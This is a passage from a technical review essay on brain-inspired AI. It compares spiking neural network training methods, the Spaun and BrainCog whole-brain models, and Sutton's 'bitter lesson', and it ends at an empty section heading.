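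Abstract ideas are harder, because it isn't clear what would count as a location or a movement. Clay suggested that people may store them in the same kind of space as physical objects, since they draw timelines and family trees and say that two friends "grew apart". These habits show that spatial thinking helps people reason, but not that cortical columns store democracy or division in coordinates. Clay also suggested that thinking might be a form of movement through mental space. When asked how Monty would learn about democracy, Clay said the question was hard to answer because the team had only early ideas about such concepts.

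## Training networks of spiking neurons

HTM and Monty do not model spikes. Other researchers think spikes are what conventional AI is missing, so they build networks of LIF neurons or similar models and train them on the same kinds of task as ordinary networks. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists plasticity (the ability of synapses to change strength) and sparse communication by spikes among the design principles for future AGI systems.

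### The case for spikes

The main argument for spikes is that their timing can carry information. In *Is Neuromorphic MNIST neuromorphic?*, Iyer, Chua and Li (2018) collect evidence that brains use spike timing. Barn owls find prey in complete darkness by detecting differences of about five microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear. Primates can classify a picture within 100 to 150 ms, during which the signal passes through about ten stages of processing. Most neurons can fire at most once in the roughly 10 ms available to each stage, so the next stage has no time to measure a firing rate. Wolfgang Maass also proved in the 1990s that spiking neurons can compute some functions with fewer units than conventional artificial neurons.

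Spiking networks could also save energy on suitable hardware, because most neurons are silent most of the time. Local learning, which HTM used and brain synapses seem to rely on, would let a network keep learning while in use.

An SNN doesn't get these benefits automatically. Iyer and colleagues point out that an SNN using only average firing rates would be less efficient than an ANN, because it would have to run for a long time or use many neurons to average accurately. It therefore matters whether trained SNNs use spike timing, as well as how well they score.

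### Learning from the order of spikes

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is the best-known learning rule taken from biology. If a synapse's input neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, it may have helped cause the spike, and the synapse grows stronger. If it fires just after, the synapse weakens. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured the effect in cultured rat neurons in 1998, and modellers usually write it as

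$$\Delta w = A_{+}\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_{+}} \ \text{ if } \Delta t > 0, \qquad \Delta w = -A_{-}\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_{-}} \ \text{ if } \Delta t < 0$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the input spike. $A_{+}$ and $A_{-}$ set the largest possible changes, and the time constants, typically around 20 ms, set how quickly the effect fades as the interval grows.

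Diehl and Cook (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, used a variant to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images. Each synapse keeps a trace, $x_{pre}$, that rises by 1 with every input spike and then decays. When the receiving neuron fires, the weight changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(x_{pre} - x_{tar})\,(w_{max} - w)^{\mu}$$

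Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the last factor makes strong synapses grow more slowly. Suppose the trace decays with a time constant of 20 ms and the target $x_{tar}$ is 0.4. An input spike 5 ms earlier leaves a trace of 0.78, so its synapse strengthens. One 40 ms earlier leaves 0.14, so its synapse weakens.

The network had one input neuron for each of an image's 784 pixels, connected to a layer of excitatory neurons. When an excitatory neuron fired, it triggered an inhibitory partner that suppressed all the other excitatory neurons. Its threshold also rose each time it fired, which kept the same neuron from responding to every image. As a result, different neurons came to respond to different typical digits. Diehl and Cook used labels only after training, to identify which digit each neuron responded to most.

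The network recognised 82.9% of the test digits with 100 excitatory neurons, 87.0% with 400, 91.9% with 1,600 and 95.0% with 6,400. Three other versions of STDP gave similar results, which suggests that the competition between neurons mattered more than the exact rule. The 95.0% was a good result for learning without labels, but the network that achieved it had about five million learned weights. LeNet-5, a conventional network trained with labels, had scored about 99% in 1998 with 60,000 weights.

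The design also made little use of spike timing, although its learning rule depended on it. Each image lasted 350 ms, during which every input neuron fired at random at a rate set by the brightness of its pixel, up to 64 spikes a second. Diehl and Cook found that accuracy rose greatly when they lengthened the excitatory neurons' membrane time constant to 100 ms, from the 10 to 20 ms typical of real neurons. The longer constant let a neuron average over about six spikes from a bright pixel instead of one.

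A more basic limitation of STDP is that the standard rule doesn't take into account whether the network's answer was right. It can find common patterns, but it can't determine how a neuron several layers from the output should change to reduce an error.

### Converting a trained network

An easier way to get an accurate SNN is to train an ANN by backpropagation and then replace its units with spiking neurons whose firing rates match the units' outputs. Consider a neuron with no leak that starts at zero and subtracts the threshold $V_{th}$ each time it fires. If it fires $N$ times in $T$ steps and its average input is $\bar{x}$, its final voltage $v_T$ is the total input minus $N$ thresholds. Rearranging gives

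$$\frac{N}{T} = \frac{\bar{x}}{V_{th}} - \frac{v_T}{T\,V_{th}}$$

The first term is the output the ANN unit would give, for inputs between zero and the threshold. The second is the error, less than $1/T$, from voltage left over at the end. With ten steps, the neuron represents both 0.3 and 0.34 as three spikes.

These errors build up from layer to layer, so an accurate conversion can need many time steps. In 2019 Abhronil Sengupta and colleagues converted a network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories. The spiking version was 70.0% accurate, about half a percentage point below the original, but it ran for 2,500 time steps. Conversion shows that a spiking network can carry out what an ANN has learned, but there is no reason to expect it to do better than the ANN, because all the learning happens before conversion.

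### Backpropagation through a spike

Training an SNN directly runs into a problem with calculus. To adjust a weight $w$, backpropagation multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{dE}{dw} = \frac{dE}{ds}\cdot\frac{ds}{dv}\cdot\frac{dv}{dw}$$

The gradient of the error $E$ with respect to a weight is the product of three derivatives, which measure how the error depends on the neuron's output $s$, how the output depends on the voltage $v$, and how the voltage depends on the weight. A small change in voltage that doesn't cross the threshold doesn't change whether the neuron spikes, so $ds/dv$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The gradient is therefore almost always zero and gives no guidance about which way to change the weight.

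Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, explain the usual solution. The neurons still send all-or-nothing spikes, but when the training program works backwards, it replaces $ds/dv$ with a smooth function that peaks at the threshold. This stand-in is the surrogate gradient. Several shapes work, and a common one is a triangle. For a threshold of 1 and a height of 0.3, it is

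$$\psi(v) = 0.3\,\max(0,\ 1 - |v - 1|)$$

Suppose a neuron has one input, a weight of 0.8 and a voltage of zero. An input spike raises the voltage to 0.8, so the neuron does not fire, although it should. With the error defined as $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-1)^2$, $dE/ds$ is −1. The surrogate is $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$, and $dv/dw$ is 1 because one input spike arrived. The estimated gradient is therefore −0.24, whereas the true derivative would give a gradient of zero and leave the weight at 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimated gradient raises the weight by 0.12 to 0.92. A second update on the same example raises it to 1.058, and the neuron fires.

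*Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the surrogate lets errors pass back through a silent neuron to earlier layers, but the weights on that neuron's outgoing connections still don't change. In the example, $dv/dw$ would be zero if the input never fired.

The theory is also incomplete. An ordinary gradient shows how to change a network's weights to reduce its error, but *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) shows that surrogate gradients generally aren't the gradients of any substitute error function. They have a firmer theoretical basis when neurons fire at random with a probability that depends on voltage, because that probability changes smoothly. For neurons that fire predictably, surrogate gradients are used mainly because they work in practice.

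### The cost of going back in time

If a neuron leaks 5% of its voltage at each time step, an input spike from ten steps earlier still has 60% of its original effect. Training therefore treats each time step as an extra layer and passes errors back through all of them, which is called backpropagation through time.

This requires storing the state of every neuron at every step. *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a spiking version of a standard image network that, with only ten time steps, needed about 20 times as much memory to train as the original.

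The procedure is also unlike anything known in the brain. *Traces Propagation* (2025) points out that it needs the whole recorded sequence and a global clock. A network trained this way uses spikes but lacks local learning, which was one of the arguments for using them.

### e-prop

Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, found a way to avoid most of the backward pass. They proved that the gradient for the synapse from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ can be written as

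$$\frac{dE}{dW_{ji}} = \sum_t L_j^t\, e_{ji}^t$$

The second factor, the eligibility trace, records how the synapse has recently influenced its own neuron. For an LIF neuron, it is

$$e_{ji}^t = \psi_j^t\,\bar{z}_i^{\,t-1}$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is a fading count of the input neuron's spikes and $\psi_j$ is the surrogate gradient, which is largest when the receiving neuron is close to its threshold. Each synapse can update this trace as time moves forward, without storing the past.

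The first factor, the learning signal, says whether more firing by neuron $j$ would raise or lower the error. Its exact value depends on how each spike affects other neurons in the future, which isn't known yet. Bellec and colleagues' method, e-prop, uses only the error visible now:

$$L_j^t = \sum_k B_{jk}\,(y_k^t - y_k^{*,t})$$

Here $y_k$ is a network output, $y_k^{*}$ is its target, and $B_{jk}$ determines how strongly the error in that output reaches neuron $j$. The $B$ weights can match the network's output weights or be fixed at random values. Random weights are more biologically plausible, because a real synapse has no obvious way to match its strength to that of another.

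Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on a simulated version of a rodent experiment. The animal runs down a corridor, sees cues on the left and right during the first second or so, and must later turn towards the side that had more cues. Each trial lasts 2,250 ms, and the network receives a learning signal only in the last 150 ms. A network of 100 neurons learned the task, though a little more slowly than with backpropagation through time.

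The network succeeded only because half of its neurons had a threshold that rose after each spike and fell slowly. Real neurons often adapt in this way. The raised threshold acts as a memory of earlier cues, and the eligibility trace lasts as long as that memory. Without these adapting neurons, the network failed even when trained with full backpropagation through time. This controlled test showed that a biological feature improved performance, which is better evidence of its usefulness than a resemblance to the brain. But an LSTM's gates also preserve information for long periods, so the need for a slow memory doesn't favour spikes over conventional units.

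Adapting neurons were also necessary for recognizing speech sounds in TIMIT, a collection of sentences read by 630 American speakers. Networks of plain LIF neurons do poorly on this task even when trained by backpropagation through time. Adapting networks trained by e-prop did nearly as well as the same networks trained by backpropagation through time, and came fairly close to LSTMs. They used 800 neurons to label each 10 ms of sound and 2,400 to transcribe whole sentences. In the labelling task, no neuron fired more than 12 times a second on average, which is the kind of sparse activity that proponents of spiking networks promise.

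Bellec and colleagues also applied e-prop to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers, using two Atari video games. The network for Pong had 400 recurrent neurons and the one for Fishing Derby had 300, with a spiking network in front to process the screen. The Pong network reached a competitive score. On Fishing Derby, where LSTMs had done much better than networks without memory, e-prop matched the LSTM's performance. It did so with a single player learning as it played, while earlier systems had relied on many players in parallel or on replaying stored experience. These are good results for such small networks, but they cover only two of the 57 games in the usual Atari suite, and each network learned only one game.

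E-prop ignores how one neuron's spikes affect the error through other neurons, which is a known weakness. When Bellec and colleagues inserted extra spiking layers between the recurrent network and its output, backpropagation through time still solved the corridor task, but e-prop with matched weights did not. They also expect the random version to struggle with hard image classification in deep networks. This is a serious limitation for a route to AGI, because the most capable AI systems are very deep. However, e-prop suits its intended hardware, and *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* describes running it on a neuromorphic chip.

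### Local learning without spikes

A newer method carries errors through several layers while keeping learning local. Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain*, start from the observation that neurons can respond to how fast their voltage is changing, as well as to its level. In their model, the output of a neuron with voltage $u$ is

$$r = \varphi\left(u + \tau^r \frac{du}{dt}\right)$$

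where $\varphi$ is an ordinary activation function. If the voltage is rising, the neuron responds as though it had already risen further, so its output is a short-range forecast. A second set of neurons carries errors from the output back towards the input and uses the same trick to estimate future errors. Backpropagation through time gets those errors by waiting until the end and working backwards. The forecasts are accurate for signals that change slowly compared with the neurons' time constants, and less so for fast ones.

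Ellenberger and colleagues compared the method with conventional networks on two tasks. Each MNIST-1D example is a noisy sequence containing a short pattern at a random position. Speech Commands contains one-second recordings of spoken words, which the networks sort into ten commands, silence and "unknown".

| Network | Learns while the input arrives? | MNIST-1D | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
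| Ellenberger and colleagues | Yes | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Feedforward network | No | 65.5% | 88.0% |
| Temporal convolutional network | No | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| Gated recurrent unit | No | 94.0% | 94.9% |

The local method came within a few points of the best conventional networks, although it updated its weights continuously and didn't use common aids such as dropout (switching off random units during training). Its MNIST-1D network had only 42,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it matched backpropagation in an identical network, but both got almost 40% of the images wrong because the network was a simple design from the 1990s. The method needs the backward connections to resemble the forward ones, though accuracy barely fell when they were moderately misaligned.

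The neurons in these networks send continuous values instead of spikes, and Ellenberger and colleagues list a spiking version as future work. Their results support the idea that a brain-like circuit could learn through time, which is separate from the claim that spikes are the missing ingredient.

### ImageNet

The highest scores in the field come from spiking versions of the transformer, the design behind large language models. *Spike-driven Transformer* (2023) arranged the calculations to use only additions triggered by spikes. Yao and colleagues then changed how the neurons fire.

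They argue that all-or-nothing firing is a flaw. A neuron that is barely over its threshold sends the same signal as one far above it, so the next layer can't tell how important the input was. During training, their neurons therefore send whole numbers instead of spikes:

$$S = \mathrm{round}\big(\min(\max(U, 0),\ D)\big)$$

During training, a neuron's voltage $U$ is rounded to a whole number no larger than $D$. When the trained network runs, the neuron emits that many spikes instead. With $D$ set at 4, a voltage of 2.7 becomes a 3 in training, and three spikes followed by a silent step when the network runs. Yao and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent. For still images, training needs only one time step, which removes most of the overhead of backpropagation through time.

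| Model | Type | Parameters | Time steps in use | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-driven Transformer | Spiking | 66 million | 4 | 76.3% |
| Meta-SpikeFormer | Spiking | 55 million | 4 | 80.0% |
| Yao and colleagues, small | Spiking, trained with integers | 19 million | $D$ per image | 79.8% |
| Yao and colleagues, large | Spiking, trained with integers | 173 million | $D$ per image | 86.2% |
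| DeiT-S | Conventional | 22 million | 1 | 79.8% |
| Swin-T | Conventional | 29 million | 1 | 81.3% |
| CAFormer-M36 | Conventional | 56 million | 1 | 85.2% |

By these figures, SNNs of moderate size are now nearly as accurate as conventional networks. The small model matches DeiT-S with slightly fewer parameters. The large one beats CAFormer-M36 by one percentage point but has three times as many parameters. Conventional networks passed 90% accuracy in 2021, using larger models and hundreds of millions of extra images.

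The result provides little evidence about spikes as a way of computing, though, because the next layer adds up all the spikes from a neuron before using them, so their order and spacing make no difference. Apart from the rounding and the upper limit, the training equation is one that ordinary ANN units commonly use. For still images, the system is in effect a conventional network with low-precision numbers that hardware can transmit as spikes. That may be useful engineering, but it doesn't encode information in spike timing, which was supposed to make spikes more powerful.

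### Do the tests need spike timing?

Researchers have tried to give SNNs more suitable data by using event cameras. Each pixel reports only changes in brightness, as they happen, so the camera's output is already a stream of spikes. The N-MNIST dataset consists of recordings made by moving an event camera across MNIST digits.

Iyer and colleagues tested whether the timing in these recordings matters. For each recording, they combined the events from the first of the camera's three movements, which lasted about a tenth of a second, into a single still image, with brighter pixels where there were more events. They then trained an ordinary ANN on the images.

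| System on N-MNIST | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SNN trained by STDP, without labels | 91.78% |
| SNN trained by backpropagation | 98.66% |
| ANN on images with the timing removed | 99.23% |

The ANN set a record for the dataset after the researchers discarded the timing. When they tested their own SNN further, versions based on firing rates did better than versions based on precise timing. The researchers also discarded the timing in recordings of photographs in 101 categories, where the ANN scored 78.0% and the best earlier method 64.2%. That comparison is weaker, because their ANN had already trained on ImageNet.

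The table also shows accuracy rising as the methods become less biological. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the STDP network learned without labels. But Diehl and Cook also gained accuracy by slowing their neurons beyond the biological range, and Yao and colleagues did so by training without binary spikes. The clearest exception is the adapting neurons in Bellec and colleagues' networks, which helped on tasks that required memory. This suggests that biological features are most useful when the task needs what they provide.

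### The reply from time

Supporters of SNNs answer that still images are the wrong test for a system built to process signals that change over time. A photograph contains no timing information, and sweeping a camera across it adds very little. *NeuroMorse* (2025) rates the temporal information in N-MNIST, a dataset recorded this way, as "Low" and offers a dataset of common English words in Morse code instead. The input has only two channels, one for dots and one for dashes, so a network has to use their sequence to tell most words apart.

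This is a fair objection to the image benchmarks, so results on naturally temporal data deserve more weight. One popular test uses event-camera recordings of people making 11 hand gestures. *Spike-driven Transformer* reports 99.3% accuracy with 16 time steps, but conventional networks have passed 95%, and with only 288 test recordings, each one changes the score by about a third of a percentage point. The test therefore has little room left to measure further improvement.

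Spoken digits provide better evidence. In 2020 Benjamin Cramer and colleagues released about 10,000 recordings of digits in English and German, converted into spikes by a model of the inner ear. Their best SNN recognised 83%, while an LSTM recognised 89% and a convolutional network 92%. In 2023 Ilyass Hammouamri and colleagues trained an SNN that also learned how long each connection should delay its spikes. Real axons also delay spikes by different amounts. The network had about 200,000 parameters and reached 95%.

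Delays change only the arrival times of spikes, so this improvement came from using spike timing. It is the kind of result we would expect if the case for spikes is right, although the conventional baselines it surpassed were three years old and the task was to recognise 20 words.

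## Spaun and BrainCog: spiking models of a whole cognitive system

Most trained spiking networks do one kind of task. Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and engineer at the University of Waterloo, wanted a single spiking model that could see, remember, reason and act. He thinks modellers should start from those functions and then work out how neurons could perform them. In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, Eliasmith (2014) objected that the large simulations by IBM and the Human Brain Project show no interesting perception, movement or thought, which makes them hard to compare with most of what scientists know about the brain. In *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) added that brains exist to control bodies, so a more complicated brain model ought to be a better controller.

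On this view there is no single correct level of detail. Eliasmith's group mostly uses LIF neurons because they need little computation, but it has put much more realistic cells into small parts of the model. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski compares Eliasmith's model with Blue Brain in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2015), and likewise argues that an explanatory model should contain only the details that make a causal difference.

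### From a number to spikes and back

Eliasmith and Charles Anderson set out their method, the Neural Engineering Framework, in a 2003 book. *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework* (Stewart, 2012) calls it a "neural compiler". The designer specifies the neurons, the values they should represent and the functions they should compute, and the software solves for the connection weights.

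A group of neurons represents a vector $x$, which is a list of numbers. Each neuron $i$ has a preferred direction $e_i$ and fires faster the more $x$ points that way:

$$a_i(x) = G(\alpha_i\, e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$G$ is the curve that relates the neuron's firing rate to its input current, $\alpha_i$ is its sensitivity and $b_i$ is a constant background current. These values differ from neuron to neuron, as they do in the brain. A weighted sum of the firing rates recovers an estimate of the vector:

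$$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

The software uses least squares to find the decoding weights $d_i$ that minimize the total squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ over many values of $x$. It can also find weights for a function of $x$, such as $x^2$, by comparing the estimate with the function's value instead.

Suppose four neurons represent a number $x$ between −1 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their firing rates rise linearly. The table shows how each neuron responds when $x$ is 0.6, along with the least-squares weights for $x$ and $x^2$.

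| Neuron | Firing rate (spikes a second) | Rate at $x = 0.6$ | Weight for $x$ | Weight for $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100x$ when $x$ is above 0 | 60 | 0.01 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | $-100x$ when $x$ is below 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | $200(x - 0.5)$ when $x$ is above 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 0.0057 |
| 4 | $200(-x - 0.5)$ when $x$ is below −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0057 |

The estimate of $x$ is $60 \times 0.01 = 0.6$, which is exact. The estimate of $x^2$ is $60 \times 0.0039 + 20 \times 0.0057$, or about 0.35, and the true value is 0.36. Both calculations use the same spikes with different weights. With only the first two neurons, the best estimate of $x^2$ would be 0.45, so the extra neurons make the answer more accurate.

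To send the result to another group, the software multiplies each decoding weight by the receiving neuron's preferred direction and sensitivity:

$$w_{ji} = \alpha_j\, e_j \cdot d_i$$

These products are the synaptic weights of the finished network. The number 0.35 exists only as the combined effect of many synapses on the next group of neurons.

Connecting a group to itself gives it behaviour over time. If synapses smooth their input with a time constant $\tau$, and the group feeds a multiple $A'$ of its own value back to itself, then without other input

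$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + A'x$$

When $A'$ is 1, the feedback cancels the decay and the group holds its value, though small decoding errors make that value drift. Other choices of $A'$ produce other behaviour. The *NEF summary* in the documentation for Nengo, the research group's simulator, gives an example in which 200 neurons represent two numbers and feedback between the numbers produces a steady oscillation.

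### Binding symbols together

Remembering the list 4, 7, 2 requires remembering the order as well as the digits. Eliasmith's models represent both with semantic pointers, which are vectors that compress richer information. The visual part of his best-known model, Spaun, compresses a 784-pixel image into 50 numbers. Similar images produce similar vectors, so a pointer keeps some of what the image means while being much easier to store and pass around.

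The model joins two pointers by circular convolution, which combines vectors $a$ and $b$ of length $n$ into a third vector of the same length:

$$c_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_j\, b_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

If $b$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, this simply moves the entries of $a$ round by some number of places. With ordinary random vectors, it produces a scramble that resembles neither $a$ nor $b$. The model binds each digit to a pointer for its position and adds up the results:

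$$M = \text{FOUR} \circledast P_1 + \text{SEVEN} \circledast P_2 + \text{TWO} \circledast P_3$$

To find out what was in third place, the model convolves $M$ with an approximate inverse of $P_3$, made by keeping that vector's first entry and reversing the order of the rest. This undoes the third binding and leaves TWO plus noise from the other two items, and the model picks the digit closest to the result. Convolving $M$ with the inverse of TWO gives $P_3$, the position of the 2. Each item adds noise, so the model makes more mistakes on long lists, as people do.

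### Eight tasks in one network

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) combines these methods in Spaun, a network of 2.5 million spiking neurons. Spaun receives a series of images, each shown for 150 ms with 150 ms blanks between them, and writes its answers with a simulated arm that has mass and inertia. The letter A followed by a digit specifies which of eight tasks to do. A model of the basal ganglia then controls how information flows between parts of the network. The same circuits serve several tasks, and the researchers don't change the model between tasks.

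| Task | Example or description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Draw a digit in the handwriting shown | Shown on sample drawings |
| Recognition | Write the digit shown | 94% correct (people: about 98%) |
| Learning from reward | Find the best of three options as the odds change | Choices followed the rewards |
| List memory | Write back a list | 17 of 22 human averages fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals |
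| Counting | Start at one number and count up by another | Reproduced human reaction times |
| Questions about a list | What is in second place? Where is the 7? | Produced a new prediction about human behaviour |
| Finding a rule | 0074 becomes 74, so what does 0014 become? | Solved, a first for a neural model |
| Completing a pattern | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88% after adjustment (people: 89%) |

No other spiking model had anything like this range, but Spaun's individual scores need careful interpretation. The human score for digit recognition comes from a different collection of digits, and a conventional network had reached about 99% on Spaun's collection in 1998. The pattern task is modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, but uses strings of digits instead of shapes. The human score of 89% covers only the 5 of the test's 36 matrices that rely purely on working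 out a rule, so Spaun matched people on one kind of reasoning rather than on the whole test.

The list-memory result is stronger evidence that Spaun resembles a person. Eliasmith and colleagues made 40 versions of the model for each list length, randomly varying the neurons so that the versions could stand in for different people. Like human volunteers, these versions recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. The match is good but not exact, since five of the human averages fell outside the model's range.

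Spaun was also slow. Mundy reports in *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker* that a large computing cluster needed 2.5 hours to simulate one second. The Waterloo group's later software ran models of this size at least 50 times faster on inexpensive hardware.

### Spaun 2.0

The second version has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) reports that it remembers lists and completes patterns more accurately than the first, accepts colour images of 256 × 256 pixels, and adapts when an unfamiliar force pushes on its arm. It can sort photographs into a thousand categories, although Eliasmith says the best non-spiking networks do this better.

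Spaun can also follow instructions that combine its skills. In a demonstration from Eliasmith's 2023 talk, the model sees 1 become 3 and 2 become 4, and works out that the rule is to add two. Asked for the second item in a new list, it writes 7. Told to apply the rule to the list, it writes 6, 9, 4. Finally, it applies the rule to the position number from the earlier question, 2, and writes 4. The last two steps reuse information from earlier ones, which few spiking-neuron models can do. But every step comes from a small vocabulary of instructions that the designers built in, and the reasoning still concerns digits.

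### What the designers supplied

The strongest objection to Spaun as a route to AGI is that it didn't learn most of what it can do. The designers decided how to represent numbers and lists, which operations each task needs and when the basal ganglia should switch between them. The software then solved for the weights. Only the reward task changes weights while the model runs, and Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledge that Spaun "is unable to learn completely new tasks". A person has to design each new ability, and going from eight tasks to twelve took six years. General intelligence would need far more abilities than anyone could add this way.

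Eliasmith and colleagues answer that a biologically plausible rule could learn the weights, and that they used optimisation because it is faster. This only partly meets the objection. Such a rule adjusts weights to reduce an error, so something must define the correct output, and in Spaun the designer does this. Training can produce some breadth without this kind of design. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (2023) describes a single spiking network that learned several simple tasks from cognitive neuroscience, although it has no eye or arm and nothing like Spaun's chain of instructions.

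Their better reply is that Spaun's purpose is to test a theory of how one brain coordinates many tasks. The timing of its responses depends on four neurotransmitter time constants, which the researchers took from physiological measurements instead of adjusting them to fit behaviour. The model's match with human counting times is therefore real evidence for the theory. Spaun also learned from reward without getting worse at its other tasks, which can't be tested in a model with only one task.

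Spaun's ability to perform the tasks is weaker support for the theory. The Neural Engineering Framework can approximate almost any function the designer chooses, so a working model shows that spiking neurons could run the designer's method. Only the comparisons with people bear on whether the brain uses that method. The spikes make Spaun a better model of the brain, but they aren't the source of its abilities, since an ordinary computer program could do the same vector arithmetic much faster without neurons.

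### BrainCog

BrainCog, developed by Yi Zeng's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, relies more on learning than Spaun does. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *BrainCog*, criticise Spaun as unsuitable for the complex tasks that deep learning can handle. BrainCog is an open-source library of neuron models, learning rules and models of brain areas, from which researchers can assemble spiking networks. Its long-term aims, described in *Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Engine for Brain Simulation and Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence*, include artificial brains for "conscious living machines".

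The paper covers a long list of demonstrations, many of them from the team's earlier work. The table gives the main ones.

| Ability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits, learned by STDP without labels | MNIST | 97.9% |
| Recognising gestures, learned by a form of backpropagation | Event-camera recordings | 98.3% |
| Making decisions | Flappy Bird, a simple video game | Similar to human players |
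| Learning from reward in a deep network | Atari games | Better than the original conventional version |
| Remembering music | 331 piano pieces, recalled from their titles | 99% accurate |
| Composing music | Ratings by 41 listeners | Distinct styles, and some pieces "sound nice" |
| Recognising oneself | Three identical robots at a mirror | Robots identified their own reflections |
| Predicting others' actions | Simulated agents with blocked views | The agent helped others avoid danger |
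| Holding an image in memory | A model column of prefrontal cortex | Human neurons did better than rodent ones |

The digit score is high for a network trained with STDP. With only ten training images, the network scored 51.5%, compared with 47.1% for a similar ANN. Each robot passes the mirror test by learning how its arm movements look and then finding the reflection that moves the same way, so passing does not necessarily show self-awareness. The paper explains the design of its networks for reasoning about cause and effect and storing common-sense knowledge, but gives no score for them.

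Two of the experiments compare neuron models directly. In the memory task, Zeng and colleagues kept the wiring the same and replaced rodent neurons with human ones, whose membranes need less charge to reach the threshold. The recalled images became more accurate and complete. In Flappy Bird, a simplified Hodgkin-Huxley neuron did about as well as an LIF neuron, even though it describes the cell in more detail.

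BrainCog covers more abilities than Spaun, but mostly in separate networks. For example, the network that plays Flappy Bird can't recall a piano piece, whereas Spaun does all its tasks with one set of circuits. The most ambitious attempt to combine BrainCog's parts is BORN, an unfinished system that the team ultimately intends for general-purpose AI. In its demonstration, a humanoid robot looks at a picture, classifies its emotion, chooses or composes matching music and plays it on a piano. The demonstration joins perception to action, but designers again fixed the order of the steps, and the paper reports no score for the whole sequence.

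The project's largest simulations, of macaque and human brains, produce spiking activity but do not perform any of the tasks in the table. The macaque model has 1.21 billion Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and the human model has 0.86 billion neurons, about a hundredth of the number in a human brain.

### Work since Spaun

Recent models in Spaun's tradition mostly cover single functions. In 2026, *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* covered movement, and *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* covered how people store and retrieve words. Such models are useful for studying particular abilities, but they don't extend the range of functions that made Spaun unusual.

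*Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to get that range, using models that take their wiring from real brains, run in continuous time, perform many kinds of task, and produce signals that researchers can compare with brain scans and recordings. Modellers would first adjust such a model until its resting activity looked realistic, then train it on tasks by following gradients through its equations. Training would supply many of the weights that Spaun's designers calculated in advance.

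So far this is a plan with only partial examples to support it. Senden and colleagues describe one example, in which Goulas and colleagues built networks with wiring patterns from real brains and trained them on memory tasks. The wiring affected how the networks learned, but they performed well only once their connection strengths had become varied enough.

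## The opposing view: general learning methods at large scale

Opponents of copying the brain go further than Senden and colleagues and would leave nearly everything to training. Some hold that general methods with enough computation eventually beat any built-in structure, including structure taken from the brain. Others think the brain still offers useful ideas for AI, but that engineers can use them without copying its neurons.

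### The bitter lesson

Markram cited Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as an example of what brains don't do. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a different lesson from the same match. He recalls that most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search won. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge and feature detectors with networks that learn their own.

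Sutton's explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as if they had a fixed amount. With a fixed amount, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. When much more computation becomes available, search and learning can use it, while the gains from built-in knowledge level off and that knowledge hinders further progress.

The argument depends on that plateau. Suppose a feature copied from the brain cut the computation needed for any task to a tenth. If the cost of computation halved every two years, a system without the feature would catch up with today's brain-like system in less than seven years. But the brain-like system would have improved over the same period, and it would still need only a tenth of the computation for the same ability. Sutton claims that built-in knowledge rarely gives an advantage that holds at every scale,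 and his evidence is four histories that he selected himself.

The lesson applies to some brain-inspired systems more than others. Sutton warns against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", and Monty's reference frames fit that description. Spaun's hand-designed operations on lists are open to the same criticism. The criticism doesn't apply to STDP and e-prop, because they are general learning rules and Sutton wants researchers to build in methods of learning. But neither rule has yet worked well in very deep networks.

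One of the four histories, computer vision, also contains a structure borrowed from biology. Sutton notes that modern vision networks kept convolution, which applies the same small detector across a whole image. Yann LeCun developed the first convolutional network in the late 1980s, and in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) he describes its design as loosely inspired by the visual cortex. Convolution remained useful for decades while computation grew enormously.

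### What spikes are for

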